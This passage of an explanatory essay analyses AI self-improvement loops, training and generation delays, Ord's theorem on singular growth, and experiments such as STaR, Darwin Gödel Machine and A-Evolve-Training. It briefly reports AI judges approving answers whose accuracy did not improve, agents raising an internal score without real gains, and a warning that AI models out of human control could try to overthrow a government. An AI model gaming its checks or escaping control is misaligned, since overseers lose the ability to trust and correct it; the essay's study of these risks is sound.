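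Neither starting point matches what developers have done so far. Automation has been gradual, which favours the shorter delay, but training runs have been getting longer. That may change once software improves faster, since a model that takes three months to train would then be out of date by the time it was finished. Forethought concluded that an explosion was unlikely to take less than 10 months unless runs had already become much shorter or improvements without retraining turned out to be large.

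### Starting each model from nothing

Despite its title, Forethought's note does not model retraining from scratch. Its spreadsheet counts the original 100 days of training towards every later version of the model. This is valid only if a new method can build on the old weights, and a new network design generally can't. Ege Erdil, an economist who has worked on AI forecasting, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every new model has to start from scratch. Forethought mentions his version in one sentence and doesn't give its results.

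As a made-up example, suppose training efficiency doubles every 30 days and a developer has a model that took 100 days to train. If the developer keeps training it on the same chips for another 200 days, the model will have had about 45 times as much effective training as at the start. If the developer has to start again, it does best to wait 157 days for better methods and then train for the remaining 43, by the same reasoning that gives the longest training run worth doing. The new model then has 16 times as much effective training as the original had at the start.

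That is 2.7 times less than continuous training would give, a gap of about 43 days of progress, and the gap stays the same on later dates. So if the aim is the best possible model on a given date, starting from scratch causes a fixed delay equal to the length of the best run. Faster progress would shorten the delay, to about 22 days if efficiency doubled every 15 days.

Retraining from scratch slows a self-improvement loop by more than this, because the loop needs better researchers in the meantime. For the first 157 days, the developer in the example has only the old model to work with. It could train another model during that time, but that would take chips away from research. Starting from scratch therefore makes the loop slower than Forethought's spreadsheet suggests, though there is no good estimate of how much slower.

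### Improving a model without retraining it

Developers have several ways to get more out of a model between pretraining runs:

- Repeated post-training can keep improving the same base model.
- Better tools and prompts leave the weights as they are. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a program around the model, known as scaffolding, can divide a task among several copies.
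- More computation at answer time lets a model reason for longer, or write many answers and choose the best.
- Cheaper running lets the same chips run more copies of a model, or run each copy faster.
- Continual learning would let a model go on changing its weights as it worked, without waiting for a separate training run.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the value of such methods in a common unit, using results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. For each method, they looked up how well a model did with it and estimated the training compute $C'$ the model would need to do as well without it. If the model was originally trained with compute $C$, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means the method helped as much, on that test, as training with five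 times the compute.

Most of the methods studied had gains above 5, and many above 20. Fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 | 0.1% | same |
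| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| An agent that searches among possible solutions | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | over 22 | 0.04% | same |

The last method is a small self-improvement loop. The model wrote puzzles and solutions, a program checked the solutions, and the researchers trained the model on the correct ones before starting again. The gain was large partly because it was measured against models with no fine-tuning for coding.

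Choosing the best of 100 answers made a small model better at school mathematics than one with 26 times as much training, but it also took 200 times as much computing power to run. A developer with a fixed stock of chips that used this method for all its automated researchers could run only one two-hundredth as many. That would be worthwhile if one good researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, but not if research depends mostly on the number of researchers.

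The gains were also often narrow. When researchers at Google fine-tuned a language model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, a version with 8 billion weights beat an unimproved one with 540 billion on hard mathematics problems. On two easier tests, the same fine-tuning helped only about as much as five times more training. More pretraining, by contrast, tends to help with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues warned that researchers may choose tests that favor their methods, and that a high gain can mean that extra training does little for that test. One of their own estimates was equivalent to 1.2 million times more training, which they considered implausible.

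Multiplying the gains together would be a mistake. In one coding system, six techniques raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but the share fell slightly when three of the six were added. Together, the six techniques helped about as much as six times more training. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how large the combined gain could become as researchers added more methods, or how it would change with larger models.

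Developers at the frontier can't get some of these gains. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one, which was worth about ten times more training in one case studied, but the best model in the world has no better model to learn from. Other gains are already in use. Reasoning step by step was a prompting trick in 2022 and is now part of how developers train their models, so nobody can gain much by adding it again.

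### How much recent progress came from post-training

In 2024, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements after pretraining were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, as Forethought reported. It put the gain from better training algorithms at 2.8-fold a year. Together, these gains come to 8.4-fold a year, a doubling every 3.9 months. If a developer had to keep its base model and could use only the gains after pretraining, the doubling time would be 7.6 months, so progress would continue at about half the speed.

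This is the most useful figure available, but it has weaknesses. It was an informal estimate in a company policy document, made before most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Developers also released new base models throughout the period, and some methods work only on models that are large enough. The threefold annual gain may therefore have depended partly on those new models, in which case it would not have continued without them.

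Davidson gave a lower figure in comments on an online forum in 2025. He started from returns to research of 1.4, based on computer vision, and doubled them to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models. He then raised this to about 4 to account for improvements after pretraining. Doublings from separate sources add up, so on these numbers post-training and related methods contribute nearly 1.3 of the 4, or 31%. His range ran from no contribution to half the total.

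OpenAI's decision to give GPT-5 less pretraining than GPT-4.5 suggests that the share has grown. Chan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. They also cite data showing that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Much of the fall came from better software, but the price data overstate what a developer can save without retraining, because the cheapest model at a given level is often a new and smaller one.

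None of this reliably shows how fast post-training is improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists that rate among the big open problems about AI software. Companies could measure it on their own models, but releases combine new base models with new post-training, and outsiders can rarely separate the two effects.

### When the base model is the limit

The workarounds might fail if a base model has limits that post-training cannot remove. For example, it might learn to run experiments flawlessly but never to recognise a promising idea. More copies, better tools and longer reasoning would help with everything else, but eventually this weakness would hold up all the research.

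For example, suppose that later improvements can make a base model at most eight times as productive, which is three doublings. Each round of post-training takes a month and achieves half of the remaining doublings. After three rounds, the model is 6.2 times as productive as at the start, and any number of further rounds would add less than a third to that. In the time it takes to pretrain a new model, the developer has made most of the possible improvements to the old one. Progress would then come in bursts, each requiring a new base model, and over a year or more the pace would depend on pretraining after all. Each new base model would at least benefit from the existing post-training methods straight away.

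Davidson thought the returns to post-training might diminish strongly if the base model stays the same. If post-training and related methods contribute 1.3 to the returns to research, as in his figures, a loop that relied on them alone would start just above the threshold of 1, and a reduction of about a quarter would make it slow down over time. He reduced his total by much more, from 4 to 1.2, to allow for a fixed supply of chips and for ideas becoming harder to find. He did not apply one of these reductions, for scarce experiment compute, to post-training, but the others could easily be enough to push the loop below the threshold. On these figures, a loop without new base models would probably produce a burst of progress and then slow down.

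Some limits of this kind exist. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements only work once a model is large enough, so a small base model can't catch up through post-training alone. It is much less clear whether the largest models have a limit that matters for research. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed poor judgment, which might come from their base model or from a lack of training on tasks that reward good judgment.

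Data for such training may also be hard to get. Developers pay human experts for examples and build practice tasks from software that people have written, but a model can learn little from either once it is better than the experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion but not stop it. Reinforcement learning already produces some such data. The argument is most convincing for work that a program can check, such as coding, and least convincing for choosing research questions, where the agents did worst.

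Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far repeated post-training and more efficient training can go. That is a fair judgment of the evidence, but neither has to succeed completely. If post-training keeps a model improving for three or four months, the developer has time to pretrain the next one, and shorter pretraining runs would reduce the time that post-training has to cover.

A developer could test much of this by applying its latest post-training methods to a base model from two years ago. If the result performed almost as well as its current models, new base models would matter less than most people think. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress.

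## Whether progress can run away when every generation takes time

Shorter training runs and repeated post-training can reduce the generation time, but neither reduces it to zero. The standard equation for research progress leaves out generation time, and if returns are high enough, it predicts that software will become infinitely good on a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) found that when each generation takes time, there is no such date unless the generation time falls quickly towards zero.

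### Three kinds of growth

Growth is exponential if $A$, the measure of AI's ability, rises by the same percentage every month. It is faster than exponential if the percentage keeps rising past every fixed level, so that $A$ eventually overtakes any exponential curve. Ord calls growth singular if $A$ also reaches infinity on a finite date. He isn't sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, and he treats the date as a warning that something missing from the equation must take over before then.

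In the equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time whenever the growth exponent $p$ is above 1. If $p$ is 2 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 3 months, the third takes 1.5 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 12 months.

Every curve in this family that beats an exponential is singular, so it is easy to treat the two properties as one. They come apart if the speed of progress can depend on ability in any way at all, $dA/dt = f(A)$, as long as $f$ stays positive. A small gain $dA$ then takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, and the time from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity is

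$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite. For $f(A) = kA^p$, that again requires $p$ to be above 1.

For $f(A) = kA\ln A$, the integral is infinite. To see what $A$ does instead, write $x = \ln A$. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{kt}}$$

The logarithm of $A$ grows exponentially, so $A$ grows as a double exponential. If the logarithm doubles every year, $A$ goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. However, $A$ remains finite on every date.

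| $dA/dt$ is proportional to | How $A$ grows | Infinite on a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{A}$ | As the square of time | No |
| $A$ | Exponentially | No |
| $A\ln A$ | As a double exponential | No |
| $A(\ln A)^2$ | As $e^{1/(t^*-t)}$ | Yes |
| $A^2$ | As $1/(t^*-t)$ | Yes |

Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and singular growth is narrow here. Growth could fall in this zone if $A$ were the number of automated researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of $A$, because they learn a little from one another. But it could easily fall outside the zone if researchers duplicate work or ideas get harder to find.

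The zone shows that a rising growth rate is weak evidence of singular growth. Suppose a measure of AI ability, $A$, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, $A$ would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and never reach infinity.

### Why a fixed generation time removes the date

Feedback always moves in steps, though the steps are often too short to notice. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. A smooth curve describes this well enough, but it can be badly wrong when the steps take months.

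If $A$ starts at 1 and each generation adds $A^2$ to it, the next values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The matching continuous equation, $dA/dt = A^2$ with time counted in generations, reaches infinity after one generation, when the stepwise version has only doubled. If a generation takes 6 months, the stepwise version is above 3 million two years after that, but still finite.

If every generation takes the same fixed time, $A$ stays finite at every date, however large the gain per generation. Only finitely many generations can finish by any date, and each brings a finite gain. The same holds if generation times vary but never fall below some positive minimum.

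### Generations that keep getting shorter

Let $T_n$ be the time that generation $n$ takes and $\Delta A_n$ the gain it brings. Ord's main theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

If generations take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, the first $n$ take $12(1 - 2^{-n})$ months, so infinitely many finish within 12 months. For $A$ to grow without limit in that time, each generation needs to add only a fixed amount. The gains can even shrink, provided their sum is still infinite.

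Generation times can approach zero and still add up to an infinite total. If generation $n$ takes $6/n$ months, the first five take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, much like the example above. But the first ten take 17.6 months in total, the first hundred take 31, and the sum grows without limit.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But later doublings would have to take days and then hours, and no factory can produce a new generation of chips that quickly. Making faster chips has also taken more and more labour and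 money.

Exceeding one of the theorem's conditions can't make up for falling short on the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In one, generation times fall as $1/n$ and each generation multiplies $A$ by $2^A$. In the other, they fall very slightly faster, as $1/n^{1.01}$, and generation $n$ adds only $1/n$ to $A$. Only the second loop is singular. But if both start with $A = 1$ and a first generation of 6 months, then after four generations, or about a year, $A$ has 620 digits in the first loop. In the second it has roughly tripled, and it won't reach infinity for another 49 years. Whether growth is singular is therefore a very poor guide to how fast it will be over any period that people can plan for.

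Doubling times can keep shrinking while generation times stay the same, so they are no substitute for generation times. Suppose each generation takes six months and successive generations bring one, two, four and eight doublings of $A$. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and could keep halving forever. After two years, $A$ has grown 32,768-fold. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

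### A three-month delay in the standard equation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a delay straight into the standard equation. The number of automated researchers depends on how good the software was $D$ months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is now:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\big[k\,A(t-D)\big]^{\lambda}$$

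Any fixed delay $D$ between generations, however short, provably prevents progress from becoming infinite at a finite date, whatever the value of $r$. During any period of length $D$, all the AI researchers at work run on software that existed when the period began, which limits what they can discover in that time.

If $r$ is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential in the long run, with the logarithm of $A$ doubling every $D\ln 2/\ln r$ months. For a three-month delay and an $r$ of 1.386, from the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, the doubling time is 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in that time.

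The delay also makes a large difference well before infinity. The table uses the same estimates and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The middle column comes from solving the delayed equation step by step, assuming software had not improved in the three months before the start.

| Time from start | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Three-month delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
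| 12 months | 6-fold | 5-fold | 26-fold |
| 24 months | 40-fold | about 50-fold | Infinite since month 17 |
| 36 months | 256-fold | about 4,800-fold | |

Without a delay, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 15 months, when software is about 360 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues gave 17 months for this point, which fits a first doubling that takes the full 4.5 months. Here the first doubling takes just under 4 months because progress already speeds up during it. With the delay, progress is slightly slower than steady doubling at first, because ideas get harder to find before the researchers get any better. A 360-fold gain then takes about two and a half years, and progress at that point is only 2.4 times its starting speed.

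These figures probably overstate the effect because they assume that every improvement takes three months to reach the researchers, whereas a developer can use better tools or cheaper inference within days. Li and colleagues caution that their proof does not cover a loop in which some improvements feed back immediately. A developer could also shorten the delay over time.

People who build continuous models have already accepted part of the argument. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Eth, published a paper a month after Ord. According to Li and colleagues, that paper treats infinite progress as the point where its model breaks down, and notes that some research steps have to happen one after another. Forethought had argued earlier that developers could keep shortening training runs and experiments, which is the route to runaway progress that Ord's theorem leaves open. The remaining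 disagreement is mostly about how short those runs and experiments can get.

The time each generation takes affects how to read a forecast such as *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Its simulation reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Such a date can still be a rough guide to when growth becomes extremely fast, but a continuous equation is reliable only while the generation time is much shorter than the doubling time. A generation that includes new pretraining takes six months, which is already longer than a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the equation is doubtful from the start.

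### How short a generation could become

Suppose the first generation takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, but never less than one month. The first three generations take 10.5 months in total, and each later one takes a month. By the end of the second year, the loop has completed 16 generations. If each generation doubles $A$, growth settles at about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still only exponential. If each adds a fixed amount, $A$ settles into linear growth.

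Ord thinks some kind of floor is very likely. The loops that improve AI take anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. Davidson and colleagues likewise found the shortest delays in software and the longest in building chip factories. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of gains soon unless the slower parts improve as well, because the short loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffolding while its weights stay the same will probably not improve much.

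Models that think faster shorten only part of each generation. Suppose a six-month generation consists of two months of thinking and programming, one month of waiting for experiments, and three months of training and testing. Researchers who think a hundred times faster would cut the first part to less than a day, but the generation would still take four months. If experiments, training and testing also became ten times shorter, it would take about 13 days. Better algorithms might achieve that, but the value of some ideas only becomes clear in large runs, and the updates in a training run have to happen in order, however many chips a developer has.

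Some training also depends on events outside the computer. By contrast, the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours because it could play against itself as fast as its hardware allowed. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the hope that AI will invent a way to learn as efficiently as people do, so that it needs only a little human data or real-world use to learn a new field. The article predicts that this will require new paradigms. Until then, a model that has to learn from laboratory work or customers must wait for experiments to finish or customers to respond.

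Continual learning would blur the line between one generation and the next, but the theorem would still apply. The relevant delay would then be the time between finding an improvement and having researchers who benefit from it, and Ord shows that this too must shrink towards zero for growth to be singular. The delay might be hours for a lesson that a model picks up on the job, but for a new network design it would still include the time to train new weights.

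Rules can set a minimum time between generations even where technology does not. As long as Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build later ones, a loop that runs through such models cannot reach a singularity, in the sense of infinite progress in a finite time. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, though older models could keep working during the wait.

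With a floor on how short generations can get, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Growth starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over their work, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations are about as short as they can get, growth continues at a much higher but steady rate, and it finally flattens as AI nears some ceiling. That ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. It might come from the design of silicon chips, from neural networks as a method, from missing training data, or from flaws in the AI that started the process.

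### When infinity is only a matter of units

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the time between an agent's mistakes might rise from 10 hours to 100 and then 1,000 in later versions, and it goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizons are roughly this type of measure. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the sort of task METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or be slow to learn from a few examples. Efficiency has a similar weakness as a measure, because unlimited computing power may not help much with work that nobody knows how to grade.

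Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the units. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Singular growth, which reaches infinity in finite time, is less sensitive to the choice of units, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because singular growth depends on what happens at levels of ability that nobody has reached. Even the easier task of telling accelerating progress from steady progress can take a long time. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who knows far more than real observers do. This observer sees every new idea arrive and knows both the starting pace and how much it would accelerate. In their model without a delay, if each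 idea doubles software efficiency, the observer must see nine ideas to be right 95% of the time. The ninth arrives after about 17 months on average, less than two months before the model reaches infinity. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer can tell after about seven months, ten months before infinity.

### Danger without an infinite curve

Ord himself says that none of this makes self-improvement safe or slow. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even though the curve would keep the same shape. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2026 interview with him, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that leaves open the possibility that it will.

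Other warnings don't depend on growth becoming infinite either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concerns a century of technological progress in a few years. Davidson's 2023 model, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, showed continuous but steep progress, with AI going from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned that a swarm of AI models out of human control could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

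A fixed generation time could even make fast progress more dangerous. Twelve monthly generations that each double efficiency give a 4,096-fold gain in a year, and so do four quarterly generations that each multiply it by eight. With quarterly generations, a developer has four models to test along the way instead of twelve, and each is a much larger jump from the one before. Larger jumps also make a small lead more valuable. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a company three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency grows eightfold every quarter, the same lead makes its software eight times as efficient.

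For such large jumps to add up to a thousandfold gain in a year, each of four quarterly generations has to make software 5.6 times as efficient. At the rate Anthropic informally estimated in 2024, 8.4-fold a year, the gain per quarter is a factor of 1.7. Efficiency would therefore have to double a bit more than three times as often, for a whole year, while ideas get harder to find. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI can deliver that pace. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. This is a more serious obstacle to a few large jumps than Ord's theorem, which limits how often generations can come but not how much each one can gain.

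## Experiments in which AI improves itself over several rounds

Good's argument gives no reason to expect gains to stay large from one round of self-improvement to the next. Researchers have tested whether they do on a small scale by letting an AI system improve something, using the improved version, and repeating. Many of these rounds take hours or days instead of months, so one team can watch dozens of them.

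The experiments differ so much that calling them all self-improvement is misleading. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that names such as self-refine, self-reward and self-play hide enormous differences in ambition and risk. The most important feature of a self-improvement loop is what each round passes on to the next.

| What the AI does | What carries over | What usually stays fixed |
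|---|---|---|
| Trains on its own outputs | New weights, or better training examples | The training method |
| Rewrites the program around a model | Prompts, tools and code | The model's weights |
| Looks for better training code | Faster code or a better training recipe | The AI that does the looking |
| Designs a successor | A new model that takes over the research | Nothing, in principle |

Only a system that designs its successor completes a generation, and nobody has publicly shown a system doing this for a frontier model without human help. The other three leave at least one important part of the loop unchanged.

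### Training on a model's own outputs

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". A language model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers. When it got a question wrong, the researchers showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process until performance levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original base model, so improvements carried over only through better training examples. On a test of common-sense questions, the final model performed about as well as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

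An answer key is a strong check, but it can't separate good reasoning from luck. That test offered five choices, so a blind guess would pass one time in five, and the reasoning given with it would pass too.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, trained a model without an answer key. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and was trained to prefer its best answers to its worst. The resulting model wrote and scored the answers in the next round, so improvements in scoring carried over too. Three successive models won about 10%, 15% and 20% of comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. However, another language model judged those comparisons, and the answers more than doubled in length across the three models. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so part of the gain may be due to length alone.

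A model's ratings of its own answers can also rise without its accuracy improving. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden answer key stayed the same. The paper also cites a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task they were for.

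### Model collapse

Training on generated data might even destroy what a model has already learned. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024, in *Nature*) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. They observed what they called model collapse, in which rare material disappeared first and later models produced increasingly poor text.

Rare material can disappear by chance alone. Suppose a pattern occurs in one text in a thousand, and each model learns from a thousand texts written by its predecessor. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training texts, there is a 37% chance that the first generated set does not contain the pattern. A pattern that has disappeared can't come back, because no later model sees it. After five generations, the chance that it has gone is about 73%. If this happened in a self-improvement loop, each round would leave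 the model with less varied texts to learn from.

But a developer can keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they kept a tenth of it in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the real text and added each generation's text to it, and the models did not collapse. In the example above, the pattern can't vanish if the original texts stay in every training set.

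Filtering also helps because an outside check adds information the model did not have. If only 30% of a model's programs work and a test removes the rest, the next model learns only from working programs. Model collapse is therefore a weak objection to loops with good tests, though it is a much stronger one when only the model checks its own work.

However, filtering reduces variety. If a model tries equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, 90% of the solutions that pass the filter will be for easy problems. Problems it never solves contribute nothing. STaR's method of revealing the answer was one way around this, but it works only if somebody knows the answer.

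### Rewriting the program around a fixed model

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a simple program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, but the language model stays the same. The new version goes into the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

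A run of 80 iterations took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent. The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. It could now view part of a file instead of all of it, and make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent making the changes never improved, and gains tapered off quickly. In the other, each agent could build only on the latest version, and one bad change made later progress harder. The archive avoided this problem. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents but led to better versions later.

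The 30-point gain probably overstates what self-improvement added. The starting agent was deliberately simple, and the final one was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results others had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents. Much of the gain may therefore have come from catching up with existing designs.

Selection can also inflate the scores, because an agent that does best on a few tasks is partly lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to other tasks. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the system chose agents by their results on 50 tasks, and the score on those tasks rose from 14% to 38%. The agent that scored 38% reached only 30.7% on the full set of tasks.

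Still, the improvements carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran both programs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original solved 23% and the evolved one 33%. A developer could therefore keep at least some of these gains when replacing the base model.

More recent work shows gains shrinking over only a few rounds. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports 13 rounds of changes to the program around a fixed model with 4 billion weights. The score on 48 development tasks rose from 15.6% to 20.4% in the first round, to 22.1% in the second and to 22.5% in the third. In rounds 4 and 5, the judge rejected every proposed change. Progress then resumed, helped by three changes to the model's tools. However, only four of the ten changes that the system kept mattered when the researchers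 removed them. One version scored 30.5%, then 26.9% after the researchers let the model read more text at once. That difference is larger than the combined gains of rounds 2 and 3, so small gains in such experiments are weak evidence of improvement.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can edit only part of it because its rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive are fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well whole family lines of agents perform, on the theory that a mediocre agent is worth keeping if its descendants are excellent. These changes improve the search but don't give the underlying model new knowledge or judgment.

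### Finding better training code

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs by trial and selection, found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications used in training the company's own Gemini models. This made that part of the work 23% faster on average. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the change cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which would save less than a day on a 90-day run. The overall gain was small because the improved code must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time.

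A saving like this carries over to every later model that uses the code. But it improves the search for further savings only if the developer uses the saved time to train a more capable model and that model takes over the search. AlphaEvolve also depends on people to choose the problem, and usually to supply the program that scores the answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions.

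*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) came closer to automating model development. The Amazon system post-trained a model with 30 billion weights to solve logic puzzles, without human help after the initial setup. In each round, eight agents worked separately. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much results varied by chance, while the others tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then wrote the next round's research plan from a summary of the results.

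The four rounds took several weeks. The loop used an internal score to judge its experiments, and a competition's public leaderboard provided an outside check.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model finished eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human submission at 0.87. This is impressive for an automated system, but the gain fell from two points a round to one. By round 2, random variation between training runs was already large enough that small gains on the internal score couldn't be trusted.

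In round 3, the agents found a way to score much higher on the equation puzzles in the internal test, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system then began looking for changes that would raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery rather than mere optimisation. That seems generous, because they had already given the planning agent fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores. The loop also read the leaderboard every round, so its final score isn't a completely independent test.

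Only the research plan and a record of discoveries carried over from one round to the next. Every round started again from the same base model and the same human-checked code. Shi and colleagues had first tried specialised agents that built on each other's unfinished work, but errors and random variation accumulated. The trained model never took part in the research, so making it better at puzzles did not speed up the next round. The same system has since post-trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, though there is no human result to compare them with.

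A smaller example shows that much of the work is routine debugging. In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent had to post-train a small Google model to answer graduate-level science questions. After the first attempt, the model answered none of 20 questions correctly because it had learned to copy the instructions. The agent fixed the training format, and the model scored 30.1% on the full test, where guessing among the four choices would give 25%.

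### Whether the improver gets better

The final product can get better even if the process of improvement doesn't. Chen and colleagues propose a swap test to check whether the process has improved. Researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. If the late version produces a better system, the improver has improved.

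Few studies compare an earlier and a later improvement procedure under equal conditions. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improvement, 90 of which described their systems as recursive. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. *Darwin Gödel Machine* compares changing and fixed improvers, which is useful but weaker because the two runs were modifying different agents by the later iterations.

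Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more runs of the whole loop. A single run can succeed because of a lucky early change, and even A-Evolve-Training's four rounds were part of one campaign that nobody has repeated. Published research therefore gives much better evidence that these loops can improve a product than that they can speed up their own improvement.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robotics. Few of the systems it surveys change their own improvement procedure, and none meets its definition of recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement is also harder for robots because trials are slow, results are noisy and a failed experiment can break the machine.

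### The five levels and Bentley's criticism

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It divides self-improvement into five levels, which CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes in outline:

- At the first level, AI carries out improvement procedures that people designed.
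- At the second, it chooses how to upgrade itself.
- The middle levels add the ability to decide what new information or experience it needs and to adapt after release.
- At the fifth, it persistently improves the methods used to improve AI.

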